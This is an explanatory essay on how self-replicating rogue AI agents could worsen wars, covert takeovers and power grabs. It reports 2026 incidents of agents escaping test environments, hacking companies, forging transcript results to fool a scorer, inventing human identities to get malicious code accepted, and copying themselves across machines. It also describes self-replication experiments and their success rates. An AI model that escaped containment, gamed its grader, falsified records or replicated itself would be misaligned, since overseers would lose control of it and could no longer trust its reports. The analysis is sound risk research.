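# How rogue AI populations would complicate other AI catastrophes

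## What rogue AI populations are and how they could worsen other dangers

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that copy themselves and keep themselves running with no person or organisation in control of them. People who study AI risk have mostly treated such a population as a possible catastrophe in its own right, in which the agents spread, gather resources and become impossible to stop. It could also do harm less directly, by changing the conditions in which other catastrophes arise and making them more likely or more severe. These include wars between states, seizures of power by small groups, and AI systems in ordinary use that turn out to have harmful aims, all of which can occur without rogue agents.

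### Agents, populations and deployed systems

An AI agent is a program that puts a language model to work on a task. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, describes a loop in which the program prompts the model for a next action, carries it out, adds the result to its record of the task, and prompts the model again. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download.

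A rogue AI agent is an agent acting outside the control of any person or organisation, even briefly. A rogue AI population consists of many rogue agents that keep themselves running and make copies without human support. A misaligned deployed system is an AI system in authorised use, inside a company or government, that pursues aims its operators did not intend. For example, a coding assistant licensed by a bank might quietly weaken the bank's monitoring of its own software. The bank's staff could switch it off, but they don't know they have a reason to.

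In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were rogue for several days but never became a population. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents did not take their weights with them, so the models kept running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could stop them by shutting those computers down. The closest example of a population is a laboratory demonstration from May 2026, in which an agent installed a working copy of itself on a second machine, that copy installed another on a third, and the third copied itself to a fourth. Switching off the first machine would have left the other three running.

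### Where things stood in late 2026

Nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, wrote in October that AI systems had already broken into outside networks and out of test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into agents that exploited flaws in their containment, tests with faulty settings, a "host-trust" weakness involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study. None of these involved a self-sustaining population.

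The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argued that the public evidence on the July incident does not rule out that rogue copies persisted inside OpenAI after 12 July. He doubts that there were any, "because we'd see the fires from space by now", but that reasoning is much weaker for a quiet population than for a destructive one.

Short break-outs, however, became almost routine in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered outside systems during tests. Furze's *Rogue AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for a hacking benchmark before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI later identified six further incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed four cases in which Claude models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error gave them access to the real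 internet. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute also had incidents while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. In the most serious one, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code.

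### The self-replication experiments of May 2026

Whether an agent could do what a population requires is a separate matter, and Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested it directly. The team, from the research group Palisade, set up pairs of isolated software environments on a server. One held the agent. The other ran a web application with a deliberate security flaw, of one of four common types. A single prompt told the agent to break in, extract login credentials, and install a complete copy of a model on the target, together with the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments in all, and the basic test against the first target gave these results:

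| Model | Working copies, in runs without a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
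| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which sit on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen's instead. Their rows therefore measure how well they can copy a model, not whether they can copy themselves. The rates also exclude the many refusals. The largest Qwen model declined 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a copy in about 7% of all attempts. In the runs it accepted, it gained full control of the target 64% of the time, and most failures came afterwards, when it had to hand over to a second agent that would find and move the weights.

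Copies could repeat the process. When the team aimed an earlier copy at a new target, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. The researchers then ran a test outside the laboratory, on four machines rented in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine and did not intervene again. It reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time, and the researchers ended the run there.

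These were easy conditions. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, the next target was always at a known address, and the machines had the expensive processors that large models need. Most importantly, the researchers told the agents to replicate, so the results measure whether a model can copy itself, not whether it would try. Jack Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI*, describes a separate experiment with a similar pattern. Agents found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in 53% of those cases and then copied themselves in 88% of those, for an overall rate of roughly 37%. These agents also had ready-made tools for the copying step.

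The need for expensive hardware may not hold a rogue population back for long. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A small model, with 9 billion weights, got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps but had trouble combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The resulting population would grow slowly, doubling over days, but it would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

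### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many commentators reject the word "rogue." Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. Ortutay's Associated Press article *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) collects opinions on both sides. In it, the computing professor Vishal Misra says that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and blames lax security in the test environments. Higgins's *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026) adds the political complaint that talk of rogue machines lets the companies avoid responsibility.

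Newport makes the most detailed technical case. He argues that a program that chains together thousands of model outputs and executes them all unsupervised will drift from the goal its makers intended, so no rebellion is needed to explain the result. He also distrusts the "reasoning" text that OpenAI quoted from its agents, because models often produce plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. Several readers replied in the comments that the agents in July had worked persistently and sensibly towards a high score rather than drifting into nonsense. One reader defended describing agents as having goals because it yields predictions, for instance that the agents would have skipped many of their actions if they hadn't expected a scorer to check how they got their answers.

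The critics seem right about motive, since nothing in the 2026 incidents requires a wish to be free. An agent that breaks into a company to pass a test is still trying to pass the test. But the definitions above depend only on control, not on motive. The Morris worm of 1988 had no aims, yet it infected some 6,000 computers within a day, about a tenth of the internet at the time (Azhar, 2026, *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*).

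The dispute does matter for predicting how a population would start and behave. Agents that only pursue assigned tasks would have no obvious reason to side with other AI systems against people, and they have little reason to copy themselves unless copying helps with the task. That makes human release a more plausible origin. Air and colleagues list two routes, deliberate release and agents replicating on their own initiative. Software that someone releases on purpose still becomes a rogue population once nobody can call it back. Other effects don't depend on motive. For example, an investigator who cannot tell a rogue agent from a foreign intelligence service has the same problem whether or not the agent has goals of its own.

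### Measuring a compounding effect

A compounding factor is something that changes the likelihood or severity of another danger, whether or not it is dangerous alone. For likelihood, the effect of a rogue population is a difference between two probabilities:

compounding effect = P(catastrophe, given a rogue population) − P(catastrophe, given none)

The comparison has to be between a world with a rogue AI population and an otherwise identical world without one. A world where a population has escaped probably also has careless companies and poor computer security, which would raise the danger by themselves. The world without the population still has criminals, spies and ordinary malware, so only the danger that the population adds counts as its effect.

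Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a covert takeover by misaligned deployed systems over a decade is 4% without a rogue population. A rogue population gives security teams thousands of stray incidents to sort through, so they miss more of the important ones, which raises the chance by 2 percentage points. Alarmed companies also inspect their own AI systems more closely, which lowers it by 1 point. The chance becomes 5%, so the compounding effect is +1 point. If the inspections lowered the chance by 3 points instead, the population would reduce it to 3%, a compounding effect of −1 point.

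The effect on overall risk also depends on how likely a rogue population is to arise. If that chance is 30%, and a population would raise the probability of another catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the overall risk rises by 0.3 points. The same calculation works for severity, with expected harm in place of the catastrophe's probability. A population could also raise some risks and lower others. For example, the alarm it causes could lead companies to inspect their systems, but could also persuade a government to take control of them.

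### The "roaches of the internet"

A rogue AI population might never become more than a nuisance. Companies could patch their devices, cloud providers could close suspicious accounts, and police could seize servers, leaving the surviving agents on neglected hardware. These measures would keep the population small without eliminating it.

Versions of this idea predate today's agents. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) described a scenario in which simple algorithms go rogue and choke the internet. More recently, *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considered agents that copy only the few small text files that define them and rely on outside services to run the model. It rates them as unlikely to threaten human survival but as hard to shut down as computer viruses. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026)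 quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect while preparing for "a world where they are here to stay".

A simple model helps to show what policing has to achieve. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow an equation from the study of animal populations. Let N be the number of agents, q the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds, κ the average number it then adds, μ the fraction of agents lost during the time of one attempt, and τ the length of that time. If the agents work separately,

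τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows when κq is greater than μ and shrinks when κq is less than μ. If one attempt in ten succeeds and adds two agents (these numbers are also invented), κq is 0.2, and defenders must remove more than a fifth of the population in each interval to shrink it. Cooperation among the agents makes this harder, because a group above a certain size may then grow even though a smaller group of the same agents would die out.

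With fixed values, the equation mostly allows only extinction or unlimited growth. The roaches appear if the loss rate rises as the population grows, a variation that Crawley and Tanaka mention. Defenders notice a large population and cut it back until it causes little trouble, then turn to more urgent work, and the remnant survives. A shortage of easy victims would have a similar effect. This is a toy model, and nobody has measured its quantities for real agents outside a laboratory.

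Even the remnant could affect other dangers, because many of its effects depend less on its size than on people knowing that it exists. Once people know that rogue agents are active on the internet, the agents become possible suspects in every unexplained attack, and the real attackers can blame them. A few thousand weak agents could be enough for that. They could also serve as a warning that does little harm, in which case they might reduce other dangers rather than worsen them.

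### Three dangers and nine effects

Three dangers stand to change most. One is a covert takeover, in which misaligned deployed systems gain power from inside the institutions that use them. Another is war between states. The last is the concentration of power, in which a government, company or small group uses AI to escape the checks that others place on it. A rogue population could affect them in these ways:

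- Victims may not know who or what is attacking them, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.
- A government may blame a rival state for the work of rogue agents, the kind of mistake at issue in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise.
- States and criminals may pass off their own attacks as rogue AI, much as the 2018 Winter Olympics attackers left false clues.
- A flood of minor incidents may hide a coordinated threat, a problem for trackers such as the Loss of Control Observatory.
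- Rogue agents may help misaligned deployed systems, a possibility on which the agents' message boards of 2026 give some evidence.
- Text from rogue agents may enter the training data of later models, where an experiment with 250 documents suggests that a little can go a long way.
- The public and businesses may lose trust in AI agents that work as intended.
- Defenders may release autonomous software against the population, as someone did against another worm with Welchia in 2003.
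- Governments may treat the population as a reason to bring AI under central control.

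## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an attack from an unknown source

Hugging Face could describe its attacker in some detail before anyone could identify it. The company's technical timeline of 27 July, reproduced in part in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), dates the first recorded action to 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing on other companies' systems. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the break-in itself to 11–13 July, mostly over a weekend. In that time the agents took control of servers, collected credentials for several internal systems and copied private data, until Hugging Face's security staff locked them out.

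On 16 July, Hugging Face made the attack public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company was sure that an "autonomous AI agent system" had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It thought the agents ran on a harness like those security researchers use, but it did not know which model they used. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Hugging Face named no suspect. It hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

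Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives agents hacking tasks, when the test environment's isolation failed. Nobody at OpenAI had directed the attack, and nobody there had connected it with the company's agents until the day before the announcement.

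### From one agent to 700

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which achieved nothing, and sorted them into some 6,280 clusters. Its staff reconstructed the actions from logs on the agents' base of operations, a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online and that the agents had hijacked. They then matched these logs to Hugging Face's own. The true number of actions is probably higher, since the count includes only those the staff could recover.

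These records gave little indication of how many agents were at work. Hugging Face's engineers wrote about "the agent" in their timeline, and most early news reports did the same. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it went off and did this hack all by itself". The headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) also referred to a single model.

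On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported a much larger number in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 700 agents had taken part in the attack, out of about 1,200 that had found a way to exchange messages. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

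Part of the earlier confusion was between the words "model" and "agent". OpenAI had named two models, but one model can run as many agents at once, and the company's tests had launched tens of thousands of them. The agents also shared stolen credentials and worked through the same hijacked application, so hundreds of them probably looked like one persistent intruder to Hugging Face.

They could be told apart only with OpenAI's internal records, and even then the result depended on what people searched for. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search, for agents that had used the main message board, returned 1,196. OpenAI did not give the number of agents in its August report, but it confirmed the investigators' figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking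 incident* (2026).

### How investigators attribute an attack

Attribution means working out who or what carried out an attack, and on whose behalf. Investigators rarely find a single decisive proof, so they collect several kinds of evidence, any of which an attacker might hide or fake, and become more confident as the evidence agrees.

Investigators usually start with the servers, internet addresses and accounts that the attack came through. Somebody rented those servers and may have used them in an earlier attack. The investigators then study the attacker's tools, because hacking groups reuse code, and the same unusual program in two attacks suggests a common author. Next they look at working habits, since intruders tend to keep office hours in their own time zone, leave their computers set to their own language, and repeat the same mistakes. After that, they ask who would have a motive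 to take what the attackers took.

Governments can also use intelligence sources, such as intercepted messages, informants or access to the attackers' own network. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence officers had hacked a security camera in a Moscow building and watched members of a Russian hacking group come and go. Finally, analysts judge how well all the evidence fits together, and normally express that judgement as a degree of confidence.

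In July 2026 most of this evidence was weak or missing. The agents had rented no infrastructure. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI listed four accounts on four outside services that the agents had entered with credentials exposed on the internet. The agents used one account as a relay and another for storage. They also passed data through ordinary public websites, including some for sharing text and taking screenshots. Anyone who followed that trail would mostly have found people who had exposed their credentials but had no part in the attack. A few traces did lead to the source, however. Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server.

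The tools were also hard to trace. The agents' temporary workspaces kept starting from nothing, and the agents rebuilt their tools each time, according to Hugging Face's engineers, whom skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Code that an agent has just written has no history to compare it with. The most distinctive tool was the model itself, and Hugging Face could not identify it. Even correctly identifying a model may not help much. If it had been one of the open-weight Qwen models from the May self-replication experiments, anyone who had downloaded it would have been a suspect.

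The agents made one major advance at about 04:40 UTC on the Saturday and another eleven or twelve hours later, so the timing did not indicate a time zone. The engineers wrote that the intrusion followed a standard pattern and that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. But the number of attempts, and the speed with which the agents replaced the ones that failed, pointed to a machine. Within days, Hugging Face had established that AI agents carried out the attack, but it still did not know who was behind them.

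The motive was a better clue, at least in hindsight. The only customer content that the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Few people have any use for the answers to a hacking test, though an AI developer, a competitor or a thief who hoped to sell them might have wanted them. The agents had a stranger motive, since most of them already had the answers to their own tasks. They assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not actually make that check. When Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. An analyst who began with the usual interests of states and criminals would have been unlikely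 to guess this motive.

Intelligence sources would have been the weakest. A group of agents has no office to watch and no disgruntled member who might talk. The nearest equivalent is what the agents write, which in July included over 70,000 messages and files and a running text of their reasoning. This was probably a fuller record than any spy could have supplied, but almost all of it was on OpenAI's computers, where Hugging Face and the police could not see it.

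### Decoys and false records

Some of the records were also unreliable. Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it had to separate "genuine impact from decoy activity" in the attacker's logs, which it did with the help of AI. It gave no examples and did not claim that the agents had planted the decoys on purpose. In the later timeline, its engineers described a successful path hidden among thousands of failed ones, so some of the apparent decoys may have been failed attempts, which would have taken just as long to rule out.

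OpenAI's transcripts contain firmer evidence of deliberate falsification. A transcript records an agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. Wijk and colleagues found false results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or more than 7%. The agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while they ran another. In one of these transcripts, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST", with no pause.

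This is less sinister than it sounds, because the agents' target was the scorer. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes the false results as "easy-to-notice tests" and adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The clearest attempts to mislead people were modest. In one, an agent labelled a harmful change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic. The investigators saw no case in which an agent managed to alter the record of its past actions.

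They could not be certain, though, because a good forgery is harder to find than a clumsy one. Their transcripts and messages covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but wrote that they could not rule them out.

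It matters little for attribution whom the agents meant to fool, because a forged record that can get past a scorer can also mislead an investigator, who may have no other copy to check it against. The 7% figure is the share of transcripts with at least one forgery, not the share of evidence that was false, and most of the forgeries were trivial.

### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. In its technical report it says that it made contact on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference.)

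On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but saw no connection with Hugging Face. They then found that the agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them.

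Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the same account at Organization 1. The companies' separate investigations therefore matched on three points.

Any one of these matches could have had another explanation. Several thieves can find the same exposed password. The name of an OpenAI server might have meant that someone had broken into OpenAI and was using its computers as a relay. All three together were much less likely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI could then check its agents' transcripts. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert two days earlier, but connecting the activity with Hugging Face took evidence from both companies.

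Luck also played a part. The alert was set off by an attack on OpenAI's own systems that contributed nothing to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have gone on believing that it was only a worried customer. It had the best evidence about the attack all along, but nobody there knew to look for it. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to notice what its agents were doing. On 27 June, for example, its staff linked suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym test and decided that the test could continue. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

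### Attribution without an operator

In its admission, OpenAI identified the models, explained what the agents had been trying to do and established that no person had directed them. Hugging Face could not have settled these questions alone. People had good reason to believe the admission, since a company has little to gain from falsely confessing to a break-in.

The admission also left outsiders dependent on what OpenAI chose to release and when. On 24 July the company was promising a full report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026), and the number of agents did not become public for another month. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the independent investigators' report, although the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

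A rogue AI population would have no operator to make such an admission. If the July agents had been running an open-weight model on hijacked computers, Hugging Face might have learned little more than it knew on 16 July, which was that an unidentified AI system, working for an unknown party or for nobody, had broken in. This is an inference, because the July agents did have an operator.

A good reply is that even agents without an owner have to run somewhere. If they rent servers, the hosting company has a record of the account, the payments and the times of use. If they rely on a commercial model, its developer can see which account is sending the requests and may have kept the text. A hijacked computer still has an owner who can hand it over, and it may contain the agents' instructions and notes. The July case partly supports this reply. Hugging Face recovered a record of thousands of actions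 from the agents' hijacked base without OpenAI's help, and it got Modal to shut the agents out.

Such records would often show where the agents were running, and sometimes who first released them. They are less useful for showing that nobody controls the agents now. If the agents paid with a stolen card, the payment record leads to the card's owner, and the developer of an open-weight model has no log of what people do with their copies. An investigator might trace a thousand hijacked machines and find no one giving orders. We would expect that from a rogue population, but a careful intelligence service would try to make its own operation look the same. Notes left by the agents might help distinguish the two, if the investigator could trust them.

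Attribution would therefore still be possible, but it would usually take longer and be less certain. In July it took a week from the end of the intrusion, even though the operator was willing to cooperate and happened to be investigating its own systems. Even a short delay could be dangerous if the evidence pointed towards a hostile country. If the model had come from a Chinese company, there would at least have been a company to question, but Schneier expects that the result would have been "an international crisis".

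## RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise: how misattribution could set states against each other

Hugging Face could leave the question of who was behind the agents to investigators, because nobody had died and its staff had locked the agents out. A government whose citizens had been killed would be under much more pressure to act before it knew who was responsible. In 2025 the research organisation RAND ran an exercise that put groups of officials and analysts in that position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what the participants wanted to do.

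### Two turns, one week apart

RAND ran the same scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. RAND designed the exercise for 10 to 16 players, and the four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11. The players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied from one official and 11 analysts in the third group to all officials in the fourth.

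In the first turn, the committee learned that a huge cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attackers had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. Other countries were reporting similar attacks. The government did not know who was responsible, and the players had to advise the president on whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

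The second turn was set a week later, when the committee received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through networks worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate. They were a rogue AI population, far more destructive than anything the world had seen by late 2026.

### Three suspects and three responses

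All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, especially whether China was involved. If it was, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

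The players thought that the United States could not do these things at the same time. A rapid American mobilisation near Taiwan would look to Beijing like preparation for war, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to open their networks to American engineers while it was happening. Cooperation would also require the United States to reveal which of its systems were failing, which would be reckless if China had caused the failures.

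A wrong choice would be hard to reverse. If the committee had sent warships towards Taiwan in the first turn, it would have had to ask China for help a week later with the ships already there. The agents could have caused this just by remaining unidentified for that week, without deceiving anyone or wanting a war.

Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. They also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter this. But deterrence usually involves visible military preparations, and a rival that knows it is innocent may suspect that they are for an attack.

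The players found some "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures gain time but don't settle how to treat China. To decide that, players wanted faster attribution and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted the United States to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis.

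### How far to trust a game

Smith and colleagues present the game as a way to explore problems that nobody yet understands well. A game like this can reveal which facts a decision depends on, as this one did by showing that the three responses conflict. That finding doesn't need a large sample, because readers can check the reasoning themselves.

The game cannot be used to estimate how likely a real committee would be to blame China. The published results do not include a count of how many players favoured each response. RAND's analysts identified the main themes from written notes, and they made small changes to the scenario between runs. The players had two hours and faced no consequences for being wrong. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise shows how a confrontation could begin, but not how China would respond to an American show of force or whether the confrontation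 would escalate.

The players also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they probably thought of a rogue agent sooner than a real committee would have in 2025. The second turn then gave them the right answer as a confirmed fact. A committee facing a real rogue population might never get that confirmation, because there would be no operator to come forward as OpenAI did.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) summarises a different scenario, which RAND's European branch ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty officials at a time acted as a cabinet while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for a wave of cyberattacks. The officials argued about when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when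 they could have been responding to it. Attribution was not among the main issues, unsurprisingly, because the scenario had already named the culprits. So attribution probably dominated the American exercise partly because RAND had left the culprit open, and knowing the culprit would not have removed every cause of delay.

### A wrong suspect in 1998

The United States has made this kind of mistake in real life. In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 Defense Department computer systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. It was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, which had obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, traced part of the intruders' route to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways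 into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023).

The route, timing and choice of targets all suggested Iraq. According to the Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, deputy defence secretary John Hamre told President Clinton that the attacks might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq. The government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020, *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*). After three weeks, investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who had been guiding them.

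The teenagers had not tried to frame Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq largely because they were already close to a war with it, and the technical clues then seemed to fit. Rogue agents that wandered into military computers during a crisis could easily cause the same mistake. But the officials' suspicion did not lead to an attack on Iraq. The intruders reached only unclassified systems and killed nobody, and investigators had three weeks to identify them.

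### What one more suspect does to the odds

How an investigator reads a clue depends partly on how common each kind of attacker is. Under Bayes' rule, the investigator starts with a prior for each suspect, the probability of guilt before seeing the evidence, then multiplies it by a likelihood, the chance of seeing this evidence if that suspect were guilty. Dividing each product by the sum of these products gives the posterior, the probability of guilt given the evidence.

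Suppose a power company suffers an attack by software that writes its own tools, works without a break and never demands a ransom. Most rogue agents would leave such evidence, so its likelihood is 0.9 for them. States and criminals also use AI agents but often work in other ways, so the likelihood is 0.3 for a state and 0.2 for criminals. If nobody knows of a rogue population, the priors might be 60% for a state, 38% for criminals and 2% for rogue AI. The posterior for a state is then

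(0.60 × 0.3) / (0.60 × 0.3 + 0.38 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.274 ≈ 66%

If everyone knows that a rogue population is active, the priors might become 40%, 25% and 35%. All these numbers are invented, and the percentages in the table are rounded.

| Suspect | Likelihood of the evidence | Prior, no known population | Posterior | Prior, known population | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.3 | 60% | 66% | 40% | 25% |
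| Criminals | 0.2 | 38% | 28% | 25% | 10% |
| Rogue AI | 0.9 | 2% | 7% | 35% | 65% |

In both cases, the evidence is the same and fits a rogue agent three times as well as it fits a state. That makes a rogue agent the leading suspect when people know that rogue agents are common, but not when they think rogue agents are very rare.

If 100 attacks left this evidence and no rogue AI population were known to exist, a government that always blamed the likeliest suspect would blame a state every time and be wrong in about 34 cases. If a population were known to exist, the government would blame rogue AI every time. It would never falsely accuse a state, but it would let a guilty state go in about 25 cases.

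The worst case is a rogue population that nobody knows about. The government would still use its old priors and blame a state for each attack with 66% confidence, but states would be responsible for only 25 of the 100 attacks, so it would accuse a state falsely in the other 75. A rogue population would therefore be most likely to cause a war through misattribution early on, before anyone had confirmed that it existed. This is a good reason to publish evidence of one quickly.

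The priors have to describe attacks of the same kind as the one being investigated. A population of weak agents might account for a third of all break-ins but almost none of the attacks that kill people, so a 35% prior would be wrong after a deadly attack. The likelihoods are also uncertain. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals, especially when agents work without human supervision.

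A government also acts on explanations other than the most likely one. Even if rogue AI is the leading suspect, a 25% chance that China has begun a war might be enough to put forces on alert. Better estimates of who is responsible would make a false accusation less likely, but they wouldn't remove the pressure to prepare for war.

### How other attackers would react

The calculation so far assumes that states attack as often as before, but a model by Baliga and colleagues shows why they might attack more often. In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only an unreliable signal of who attacked. The defender gains by retaliating against the right attacker and loses by retaliating against the wrong one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face a smaller risk of retaliation, so they attack more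 often too.

Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always looks first to Russia and China, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks."

A rogue population would be an extreme case of the aggressive attacker. In the model, attackers fear retaliation, but agents without an owner have no territory to bomb and no economy to sanction. They would stay aggressive whatever the defender threatened, and they would always be plausible suspects. States could benefit from that suspicion even without planting false clues. If states responded as the model predicts, they would attack more often, adding to the rogue population's own attacks.

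In the model, the better attribution that the RAND players requested doesn't always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms strengthens it, but detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken it. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance may do best to retaliate less after especially ambiguous attacks. This supports the players' no-regret measures, which don't depend on identifying the attacker.

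### How a stray agent could start a war

During the Cold War, strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party sets two nuclear powers fighting. They mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war happened, and many people thought the idea unworkable.

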